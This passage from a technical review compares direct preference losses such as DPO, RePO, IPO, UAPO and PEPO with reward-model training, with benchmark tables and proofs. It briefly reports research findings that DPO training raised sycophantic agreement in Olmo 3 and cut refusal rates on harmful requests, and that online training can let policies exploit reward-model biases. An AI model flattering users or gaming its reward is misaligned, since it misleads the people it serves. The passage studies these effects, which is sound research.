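| Starting model | 8.3 / 12.8 | 10.4 / 25.4 | 61.7 / 78.8 | 48.5 / 61.2 |
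| DPO | 23.9 / 32.9 | 23.4 / 44.5 | 77.3 / 87.9 | 53.4 / 56.7 |
| IPO | 24.5 / 36.4 | 21.9 / 47.8 | 79.5 / 88.9 | 51.8 / 58.4 |
| RPO | 18.6 / 29.5 | 17.7 / 41.9 | 69.1 / 90.3 | 50.3 / 63.4 |
| TDPO | 12.2 / 18.0 | 14.5 / 30.9 | 64.1 / 90.7 | 48.8 / 62.8 |
| KTO | 34.7 / 52.3 | 30.4 / 63.9 | 79.7 / 90.8 | 54.4 / 67.4 |
| RePO | 36.6 / 55.1 | 27.1 / 60.1 | 80.5 / 90.6 | 54.5 / 65.5 |
| RePO_det | 35.0 / 51.7 | 26.6 / 59.9 | 80.7 / 91.1 | 54.8 / 65.7 |

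RePO beats DPO on every measure shown, and by a clear margin on the chat tests. Its results are much closer to KTO's. KTO scores higher on Arena-Hard at both model sizes and on MATH with the larger model, while RePO scores higher on AlpacaEval.

The mathematics results are weaker evidence for RePO than they appear. The researchers tuned the training settings only for RePO and RePO_det, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. DPO left the larger model worse at MATH than before training, and better settings might have prevented that. For chat, the researchers tuned every method on the smaller model, so that comparison is fairer.

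They also repeated the mathematics tests with five random seeds, letting the models sample their answers instead of always taking the most probable token. With the 4B model, KTO then led both versions of RePO on four of five benchmarks, including GSM8K (91.7 per cent, against 89.5 for RePO_det) and MATH (66.7 against 64.0). RePO_det led on the fifth, AMC23, by 1.5 points, but its scores had a standard deviation of 7.7. With the 1.7B model, RePO beat KTO on the two benchmarks from outside the training data and trailed slightly on the others. The seeds changed only the sampled answers, so the reported ranges do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

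RePO_det had mixed results on models from another family, Llama 3.1. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Base from 20.0 to 62.2 per cent on GSM8K, just ahead of KTO at 61.6. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, fell from 81.96 to 80.44 on the same test with RePO_det, while KTO raised it to 84.61. On MATH, RePO_det raised the Instruct model from 42.2 to 46.5, while KTO raised it only to 42.8.

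### Unfinished solutions

One argument is that regret inherently favours finished work, because a reader cannot be sure an incomplete solution will end well. A correct final step provably has no more regret than the average step before it, provided μ is closer to the optimal policy than to the reference policy.

To test this idea, they cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added about 30,000 pairs with the full version labelled as better. With the 1.7B model, these pairs raised DPO's score on GSM8K from 72.6 to 77.7, while RePO's score barely changed, from 80.5 to 80.3. They conclude that RePO already contains the preference that DPO had to learn from the extra data.

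A simpler explanation is that RePO gives the most weight to the end of a solution, where the final answer usually is. Testing DPO with the same position weights would show whether the rest of the regret formula adds anything. The size of DPO's improvement is also uncertain, because DPO scores 77.3 on the same benchmark in the main comparison without any extra pairs, and the gain almost disappears when measured against that score.

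### Do better scores mean that people judge by regret?

The conference abstract of *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* mentions human-annotated preference datasets, but GPT-5-mini supplied the chat labels in the main experiments. Those results show at most that RePO learns well from one model's ratings, as measured by other models.

The mathematics labels are even further from human judgement, because they came from a program that checks whether the final answer matches the known one. The check does not depend on how a solution might continue or what the writer could have done instead. If RePO works better than DPO on these labels, the position weights, the higher learning rate or some other property of the loss must be responsible, since there are no annotator expectations for RePO to describe more accurately.

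Except for the truncated solutions, which were labelled by a fixed rule, every pair also consisted of two complete answers to the same prompt. When each answer counts as a single action, regret and reward predict the same choices for these pairs, so even human labels could not have distinguished the two theories. Researchers could test the difference directly by asking people to compare unfinished solutions and varying what those people know about the model that will finish them. If people judge by V* − Q^μ, they should value the same half-written proof less when they expect a weak model to complete it.

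## Direct losses against reward models in language models

Academic, industrial and open-source comparisons have repeatedly favoured the standard two-stage recipe, which trains a separate reward model before reinforcement learning, over DPO. This is surprising because the reward model learns only from the preference pairs, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and the answers that the policy generates during reinforcement learning add none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain the result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

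### Why both routes should reach the same policy

Training a policy directly on preference pairs provably gives the same result as fitting a reward model and then using reinforcement learning, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same scores. Every reward function the reward model could learn is then the log-probability under some policy, so fitting a reward model to the pairs is the same problem as fitting a policy to them. If direct training would find the policy π̂, the best-fitting reward is log π̂. Reinforcement learning on that reward, with a bonus for randomness, leads back to π̂, for the same reason as in CPL's consistency proof. The argument also works with a reference policy, in which case reward modeling followed by reinforcement learning arrives at DPO's solution, provided that the network can represent the best-fitting policy.

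The result holds for any number of pairs, however poorly they cover the possible answers, so a shortage of data alone cannot make the two routes lead to different outcomes. But the proof requires networks that can express the same scores and training that finds the exact optimum, and real systems may satisfy neither condition.

### When the policy cannot express the right scores

No real network can produce every possible set of answer probabilities. When the policy can't represent the true rewards, DPO fits the closest scores it can represent, and which scores count as closest depends on which pairs are in the dataset. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that the results can be very bad even with only three answers.

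Three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it cannot make A more likely without making B less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets βθ to about 1, the difference between their rewards. With β = 10, θ is 0.1 and the probabilities become 36.7, 30.1 and 33.2 per cent. B, the best answer, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.97.

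Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would use all three rewards. It would set θ to about −0.05, which raises B to 35 per cent and the average reward to 2.02.

DPO would move in the right direction here if the mix of pairs were different, with most comparisons between A and B. More labels of the same kind would not help. Coverage is not the problem, since the reference policy produces each answer a third of the time.

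Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the dataset an extra adjustable number. This number can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent. A penalty discourages values that would change the policy that reinforcement learning would produce. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4 to 27.1 per cent with DPO and to 39.3 with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the gap was smaller, with DPO at 46.6 per cent and AuxDPO at 52.0. These tests show that the correction improves DPO, but they did not include a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, so they don't show how DPO compares with that standard recipe.

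The reward model can be the weaker network instead. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes whether a direct loss or a reward model produces the better policy when data are unlimited.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Standard recipe at least as good | Either can win |

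They checked these predictions with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, and used another model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. They compared the standard recipe with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new answers for a labeller to compare. The standard recipe did better when the researchers froze the first half of the policy's layers and used the true reward for reinforcement learning. DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, and also when they restricted both models.

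Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be the weaker part more often, because its task is harder. A reward model gives a finished answer a single score, but a policy generates the answer token by token, so the scores implied by its token probabilities must include the value of possible continuations.

This can also make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues analyse a two-token task in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model that exploits this can achieve an error proportional to k log d/n, where n is the number of pairs. DPO's error is proportional to d/n, because the value of what follows depends on all the features. With d = 1,000 and k = 50, the numerators are about 345 and 1,000, leaving out constants. However, the better rate requires a computationally demanding search for the relevant features. The guarantee for a method that needs less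 computation is no better than DPO's in the range where the lower limit on DPO's error applies. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models learned preferences better than DPO did when data were scarce.

### Answers that the pairs do not cover

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers in the dataset, so probability can move to answers outside the dataset without changing the loss. In the standard recipe, the policy generates its own answers during training, so the reward model and the KL penalty both act on the answers it currently tends to generate.

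*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarises a proof by Song and colleagues that offline losses such as DPO, which train on a fixed set of pairs, need data that covers all possible answers, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. They also proposed a hybrid that applies the DPO loss to those pairs and computes the KL penalty on newly generated answers. According to Swamy and colleagues, adding such a penalty does not fully close the gap with online methods, so poor coverage is probably only part of the explanation.

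Coverage can improve during training if the policy supplies new pairs. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, measure coverage with a number C, which is large when samples from the starting policy reveal little about the distinctions that matter for the target policy. In the worst case, an offline learner needs about C/ε² pairs to bring its error down to ε. An online learner needs a first batch of about C pairs, but its updated policy is closer to the target, so the next batch is more informative. In total, it needs about R²/ε² or C ln(R/ε) pairs, whichever is larger, where R limits how far the starting policy can be from the target. If C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the offline learner needs about 100,000 pairs and the online learner about 3,900, leaving out constants.

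This result holds only if every new batch is labelled according to the true preferences. If a reward model labels the batches instead, the policy moves towards that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to choose the better of two answers. The starting model scored 32.0 on AlpacaEval 2. Three passes over a fixed set of pairs raised its score to 41.3, and three rounds with fresh answers raised it to 45.4. The score after one round with fresh answers was 39.8, so the advantage came from the later rounds. Neither method was consistently better on six other tests of knowledge and reasoning.

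### How fresh the answers need to be

Offline DPO and PPO differ in both the loss and the source of the answers used for training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these factors in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by varying how often DPO received new answers.

The experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For chat, an existing reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the solutions, and each pair combined a correct one with an incorrect one. In offline DPO, the starting model generated all the answers before training. In online DPO, the model being trained generated new answers at every step. Semi-online versions updated the model that generates the answers only once every few steps. The experiments compared these methods with GRPO, which also uses fresh answers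 but does not pair them.

In the table, the chat scores (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard) come from a GPT-4 judge, and the mathematics scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Math500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 | 39.4 |
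| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 | 38.8 |

Offline DPO performs much worse than every method that uses fresh answers, while the differences among those methods are much smaller. In mathematics, even an update every 100 steps reached 58.9 per cent on Math500. With GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO moved ahead of online DPO on Arena-Hard, by 54.3 to 50.4, so neither loss is clearly better. Offline DPO's weakness in this experiment therefore comes much more from its old answers than from its contrastive loss.

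Online DPO had another advantage here, because the reward model scored many answers that offline DPO was not trained on. Swamy and colleagues removed this source of new information by training their reward model on the same pairs as offline DPO, starting from the same checkpoint. The policies were Pythia models that summarised Reddit posts. For each post, the policy generated 25 summaries, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair. The researchers then ran DPO with the same settings and number of training steps as before.

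Online DPO still beat offline DPO, with a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher as judged by GPT-4o. The gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers reduced the preference data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training brought almost no further improvement, so online DPO probably didn't win simply because it had more examples.

Sampling fresh answers during training does not always help. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, reports an experiment in which offline DPO rose about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there, while online DPO never moved more than 0.2 from it. The paper attributes this to over-optimisation, because online training lets the policy exploit the biases of an external reward model, whereas offline training uses that model only to label a fixed set of answers. But online training did better in experiments by Lanchantin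 and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, who also used external reward models. The result may depend on how accurate the reward model is for the task and how hard the policy optimises against it.

### Why a reward model might help without new information

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A fairly simple reward function may then fit the preferences, and neural networks often learn simple functions from less data. Reinforcement learning turns this reward function into a policy, so the whole procedure searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all the policies its network can express. The two methods would still agree given enough data, but the one with a reward model would do better with less.

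In support of this, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy. They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage on tasks where judging is no easier than writing, and tested this in two ways.

One test limited summaries to two words, which made them much easier to write. The other scored summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written reference. Calculating this score requires the reference, and anyone who has the reference can copy it. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point in the two-word test and not at all in the ROUGE-L test.

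Both results fit the prediction, but they could have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers the two-word ones better. A reward model also has no access to the reference summary for a new post, so it may have predicted ROUGE-L too poorly to be useful.

### The reward implied by a policy

Another possibility is that a reward model generalises better to new answers. A policy trained with DPO also defines an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), which can rank answers as a reward model does. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this implicit reward with ordinary reward models trained from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss.

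A reward model and a policy trained with a direct loss differ in how one training pair affects the scores of other answers. A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, called its hidden representation, and calculates the score from that. Training on a pair raises the score of a new answer if its representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. These representations largely reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually rises too. Training a policy instead raises the probabilities of the particular tokens in the preferred answer, which lowers the probabilities of other tokens that could have appeared in the same places. Some of those tokens are synonyms, so the score of a paraphrase can fall.

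Razin and colleagues showed this with prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained small models to rank agreement higher. Both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly, even for new prompts. When the answers were paraphrased, the reward models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit rewards ranked them correctly only 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so training had made the implicit rewards higher for reworded disagreement than for reworded agreement.

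The gap was smaller on realistic data. The next table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters after training on UltraFeedback.

| Test pairs | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

In the last row, the implicit reward scores almost ten points higher than the reward model. Razin and colleagues say that factors other than sensitivity to wording must also affect generalisation, and they leave the cause to future work. When they trained on mathematics instead, both kinds of reward reached about 97 per cent accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset. On a different mathematics dataset, reward models scored 98.8 per cent and implicit rewards 51.5 per cent. On chat and code, both were close to chance.

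Swamy and colleagues also found that implicit rewards were less accurate on new pairs, but they attributed this to the difficulty of learning to write good answers. Razin and colleagues tested a version of this explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, the policy ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for a reward model, but it wrote no correct routes.

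A policy can therefore learn to rank answers without learning to write them, which is evidence against the idea that policies rank poorly because they must also learn to write. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the difference between the final policies. The experiment also shows that a low DPO loss does not guarantee a good policy, since this policy had learned almost everything about ranking that it could from the pairs but was useless at the task.

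### Where direct losses do better

DPO's clearest advantage is that it takes less compute than PPO. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for PPO. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer doing 10^15 operations per second for a day. Offline DPO's compute is closer to that of fine-tuning because it trains on existing answers, although it needs two answers for each example and their probabilities under the reference policy. CPL also trained faster than the method with a reward model in the control experiments.

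Most of this saving disappears when DPO runs online, because the policy has to generate new answers, which then need labels. Semi-online training is a compromise that updates the copy of the policy generating the answers less often, so many machines can generate answers in parallel between updates. Lanchantin and colleagues found that this lost little performance.

DPO's simplicity also helps when a team has little time for tuning. PPO is sensitive to settings such as the KL penalty and the clipping range, while offline DPO is an ordinary supervised training run. Offline DPO can also use answers from any model, including much stronger ones. However, Lanchantin and colleagues point out that no theorem guarantees that a lower DPO loss means a higher expected reward.

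Direct training can also produce the better policy when the available reward model is poor. DPO outperformed PPO in some of Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, but Shi and colleagues note that one of those comparisons used a relatively weak reward model. That model was based on GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data.

### What developers use now

Many developers now use both approaches. *WildTrace* (2026) describes modern post-training as typically combining supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

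*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a training process that applies DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. In many of the DPO pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, writes the preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes the rejected one. The developers assume that the larger model's answer is better instead of judging the two answers directly.

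Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone made the model worse on every test, while DPO on the pairs of answers improved it, so the contrast between the two answers was essential. DPO also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point than fine-tuning alone. But on some tests that reinforcement learning targeted directly, such as the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the model without DPO scored nearly as high afterwards.

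*Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, describes a similar mixture. The developers first train the model to imitate a stronger one, then run DPO briefly, and then alternate reinforcement learning with short rounds of fine-tuning. Both recipes come from openly documented models, and companies may train their closed models differently.

When training combines DPO with reinforcement learning, the two may use different kinds of feedback. Olmo 3's DPO stage uses preference pairs, while its reinforcement learning relies heavily on programs that check mathematics, code and compliance with instructions. Training can therefore combine a direct preference loss with reinforcement learning even without a learned reward model in place of the human judge.

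The DPO stage can also introduce problems that later training does not remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before, and that the behaviour persisted through reinforcement learning. Preference pairs built from the outputs of a large and a small model led to more sycophancy than pairs judged by a GPT model.

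## What contrastive losses do where data are thin

A contrastive loss depends only on the behaviours in the pairs, so two policies can fit the same labels equally well and still behave very differently.

### An action that nobody compared

Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. People compare only the first two and choose each of them half the time. The CPL loss is at its lowest whenever the policy gives those two actions equal probabilities. Policies with probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) therefore both have a loss of −log σ(0) = 0.69 per comparison, although the second policy takes the third action, which nobody has judged, 80 per cent of the time.

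Real datasets leave the same freedom because they usually have far fewer comparisons than there are combinations of state and action. Many changes to the policy's log-probabilities therefore cancel out in every pair. The new probabilities must still sum to one, but an action outside the data can absorb the difference. Hejna and colleagues use this to construct infinitely many policies with the same loss. Their proof that CPL finds the optimal policy avoids the problem only by assuming labels for all possible segments.

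With continuous motor commands, the loss can actively favour commands outside the data. In the MetaWorld experiments, the log-probability of a recorded command was minus its squared distance from the policy's output, m. Suppose the data contain the commands 0.2 and 0.4 for some state, and every label favours 0.4. The difference in log-probability is

−(m − 0.4)² + (m − 0.2)² = 0.4m − 0.12,

which keeps growing with m. An output of 1 therefore has a lower loss than an output of 0.4, and an output of 10 has a lower one still, although no recording contains either.

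### CPL's bias regulariser

Hejna and colleagues deal with this by giving the rejected segment less weight:

−log σ(α Σ_w γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) − λα Σ_l γ^t log π(a_t|s_t)), with λ between 0 and 1.

If both segments become less probable by the same factor, the two changes no longer cancel, and the loss rises. In the three-action example with λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the loss is 0.88 for the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.43 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). In the robot example, the best output becomes 0.6, only slightly beyond the preferred command. The MetaWorld tests also used λ = 0.5, so the pull towards preferred commands was twice as strong as the push away from rejected ones.

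The regularised loss is pessimistic about missing data. It is lowest when the third action has zero probability, even if that action is the best of the three. The loss does not estimate uncertainty, since λ is the same for a pair on which annotators agreed and a pair on which they were split. The regulariser also slightly distorts what the policy learns from the available data. If people chose the first action over the second 73 per cent of the time, the best-fitting policy would take the first about 75 per cent of the time.

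Hejna and colleagues prove that if two comparisons have the same ordinary loss under some policy, the regularised loss is lower for the comparison whose segments are more probable under that policy. This result does not limit how far a trained policy can move from the data. The main argument for the regulariser is practical, since it performed best of those they tried.

### When both answers become less likely

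DPO leaves the same freedom, and training often makes both answers less likely. Suppose the preferred answer starts with a probability of 0.30 and the rejected one with 0.20. If they fall to 0.03 and 0.005, the preferred answer goes from 1.5 times to 6 times as likely as the rejected one. With β = 1, the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.22, even though the policy now gives some other answer 96.5 per cent of the time, up from 50.

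Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. They produced it by training on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with answers one token long. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

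The cause is how a language model scores tokens. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and training on a pair moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. In a simplified example with one number per token, "Never" is −2, "No" is −1 and "Yes" is 1. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +1. Moving the state by +1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, so the gap between them grows as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The more alike the two answers are, the more likely this is to happen.

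This can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, because the model already refused most of the time. After training, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. For the smaller Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain these drops.

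Razin and colleagues also used the model's hidden representations to score how similar the two answers in each pair are. When they trained on groups of 512 pairs that differed in this score, the groups with more similar answers always showed more displacement. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but above that the refusal rate dropped again. They suspect that displacement is often harmless in general chat training, where DPO has a good record.

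### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports over-optimisation in direct training with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models trained for several passes over UltraFeedback. A judge preferred the DPO model's responses to the starting model's on a growing share of prompts at first, but that share then dropped sharply. Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest did not reliably help, because that loss is only loosely related to the quality of the model's responses.

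They trace the problem to DPO's need for data that covers all possible answers. For a policy π* that one would like to match, they measure coverage with

C* = average over prompts of Σ_y π*(y|x)²/π_data(y|x),

where π_data is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. Suppose answers A, B and C make up 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the data. A policy that always gives A has a C* of 1/0.5 = 2, while a policy that always gives C has a C* of 100. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst policy, so the amount of data it requires grows with 100 even if A is the best answer. The reason is that a few lucky labels could make C look excellent, and nothing in DPO guards against this. A pessimistic method distrusts C until there is good evidence for it, so its guarantee can depend on 2 instead.

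### Imitation terms and bounded gaps

A simple remedy is to add an imitation term, which rewards the policy for giving high probability to answers in the data. For language models it is usually −log π(y_w|x) multiplied by a chosen weight. In the earlier example, where the preferred answer fell from 0.30 to 0.03, −log π(y_w|x) rises by 2.3 while the DPO loss falls by 0.47, so with any weight above about 0.2 the change would raise the total loss. Hejna and colleagues tried a version for CPL that imitates all the recorded actions, including rejected ones.

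An imitation term penalizes the policy for moving away from the data. It doesn't reduce the effect of label noise, because the policy also imitates wrongly labelled answers. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the term prevented the fall in refusals, but removing pairs with similar answers raised the refusal rate further. DPO with an imitation term also has a guarantee that depends only on C*. Barla and colleagues point out that this requires a known policy that resembles the source of the data. Such a policy is often unavailable, because many public datasets contain answers from closed models such as GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot see.

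IPO tackles a different problem, which is that DPO can always lower its loss on an uncontradicted pair by widening the gap. Its loss, as Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) write it in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, is

(log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2τ))².

The gap now has a fixed target of 1/(2τ), and exceeding it raises the loss. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training on one label can multiply the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's by at most about 148. If 73 per cent of the labels on a pair favour one answer and 27 per cent favour the other, the loss is lowest when the gap is 46 per cent of the target.

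IPO therefore limits the damage from having few labels, and conflicting labels shrink the gap further. But the target gap is the same for a pair with one label as for a pair with a thousand unanimous ones. The loss also still depends only on the gap, so the probabilities of both responses can fall together. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too, which fits the over-optimisation found in IPO models.

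### Uncertain pairs and the UAPO anchor

A trainer can give less weight to pairs with less reliable labels or correct for the labels' error rate. Robust DPO, for example, adjusts the loss for a known rate of wrong labels. A smaller weight reduces a pair's influence relative to other pairs, but it does not by itself bound the gap, because the pair's loss still keeps falling as the gap grows.

UAPO, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed in September 2025, is meant to handle uncertain labels by comparing each answer with an anchor instead of with the other answer:

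−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r_anchor(x)) − log σ(r_anchor(x) − r(x,y_l)).

Here r is the score from DPO or a similar method. A small additional layer, trained with the policy, computes the anchor from the model's representation of the prompt. Since each term contains only one answer, the method can also use unpaired good and bad answers.

Wang and colleagues interpret the anchor as an uncertainty penalty of the kind used in pessimistic reinforcement learning. Their derivation does not support this. It subtracts a penalty u(x) from the reward, but u(x) depends only on the prompt, so like any per-prompt constant it changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. The step from there to UAPO uses the inequality

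−log σ(a + b) ≤ −log σ(a) − log σ(b),

which is true for any two numbers. The anchor could take any value at all and the inequality would still hold, so it does not show that the anchor measures uncertainty.

The anchor does not limit the gap either. For a single pair, the best anchor lies halfway between the two scores, and the loss becomes −2 log σ(gap/2), which keeps falling however much the gap widens. The preferred answer's score can also fall, as it did when Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with SimUAPO, which adds the anchor to SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference policy and divides an answer's log-probability by the answer's length.

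UAPO has no performance guarantee, and its results are mixed. Compared with DPO, it raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 20.5 to 23.1 on Mistral-7B and from 68.8 to 70.2 on Gemma-2-9B, but made no difference on Llama-3-8B. On Arena-Hard it did worse than DPO on two of the three models. The best result came from training Llama-3-8B on one good and three bad answers per prompt, where SimUAPO scored 55.2 on AlpacaEval 2, against 50.1 for SimPO trained on ordinary pairs. On Mistral-7B, the same extra data lowered SimUAPO's length-adjusted score from 28.9 to 22.4 but raised the unadjusted score from 32.3 to 40.5, which suggests that it made answers longer more than it made them better.

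Wang and colleagues tested resistance to label noise by swapping the labels on 40 per cent of the training pairs. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores after training on these data, with the relative change from training on the original labels in brackets.

| Model and score | SimPO | SimUAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, length-adjusted | 26.4 (−9.0%) | 28.0 (−2.1%) |
| Mistral-7B, unadjusted | 27.2 (−14.7%) | 30.9 (−4.0%) |
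| Llama-3-8B, length-adjusted | 46.9 (−6.4%) | 48.7 (−4.9%) |
| Llama-3-8B, unadjusted | 43.9 (−2.9%) | 41.8 (−12.2%) |

SimUAPO lost less in three of the four comparisons and much more in the fourth. This is some evidence that the anchor helps with label noise. The loss does not adjust for how few labels there are or how far an answer is from the data.

### The worst case over several policies

A worst-case objective considers several explanations of the data and optimises for the least favourable one. The method that Barla and colleagues published in February 2026, PEPO, gets its explanations from an ensemble. It splits the pairs into L equal parts and trains one policy on each part with a modified DPO loss:

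−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + c).

With the positive shift c, a smaller gap is enough to explain a label. In the theory, c depends on how often people have compared the two answers. It is 0.51 if an answer has won 7 of 10 comparisons, but only 0.06 if it has won 70 of 100. In practice, Barla and colleagues tuned c and found that its value made little difference.

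After a correction that puts the ensemble members on a common scale, the final policy takes the lowest probability that any member gives each answer and rescales the results to sum to one. Barla and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal for the KL-penalised objective when the reward for each answer is the lowest of the members' implicit rewards. In the three-action example, if one member has learned (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the lowest values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which rescale to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The unjudged action gets zero probability because the members disagree about it. If both had learned (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), it would have kept its probability of 0.8.

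The main theorem states that, with high probability, the policy's shortfall from any comparison policy π* is at most of order

√(C* · e^R · |X| · |Y|²/N),

leaving out logarithmic factors. N is the number of pairs, R the largest possible reward, and |X| and |Y| the numbers of prompts and possible answers. The bound contains C* instead of the worst-case coefficient, and the method needs no knowledge of where the answers came from.

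However, the theorem applies only when the policy can set every probability separately, and |Y| is extremely large for text. It also requires many ensemble members. With 100 prompts, 10 possible answers to each and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the number of members, L, must be 43. But the language-model experiments worked best with two or three, since each additional member leaves less data for the others. The main experiments also combined the members token by token, which is faster than the exact sampling procedure but only approximates it.

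In those experiments, PEPO's win rate against the starting model rose and then levelled off, while DPO's fell. At each method's best point in training, PEPO won 76.1 per cent of comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B, against 69.7 for DPO with an imitation term and 70.7 for χ²PO, which penalises departures from the reference policy more strictly than KL does. On Mistral-7B the figures were 87.2, 72.4 and 82.8, in the same order. The UltraFeedback answers came from other models, so the conditions required by the other two methods' guarantees were not met.

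PEPO responds to both scarce data and distance from the data, because policies trained on different pairs tend to disagree where the evidence is thin. Random label noise also increases disagreement, but if annotators make the same mistake throughout the dataset, all the policies will learn it.

### The worst case over calibrated rewards

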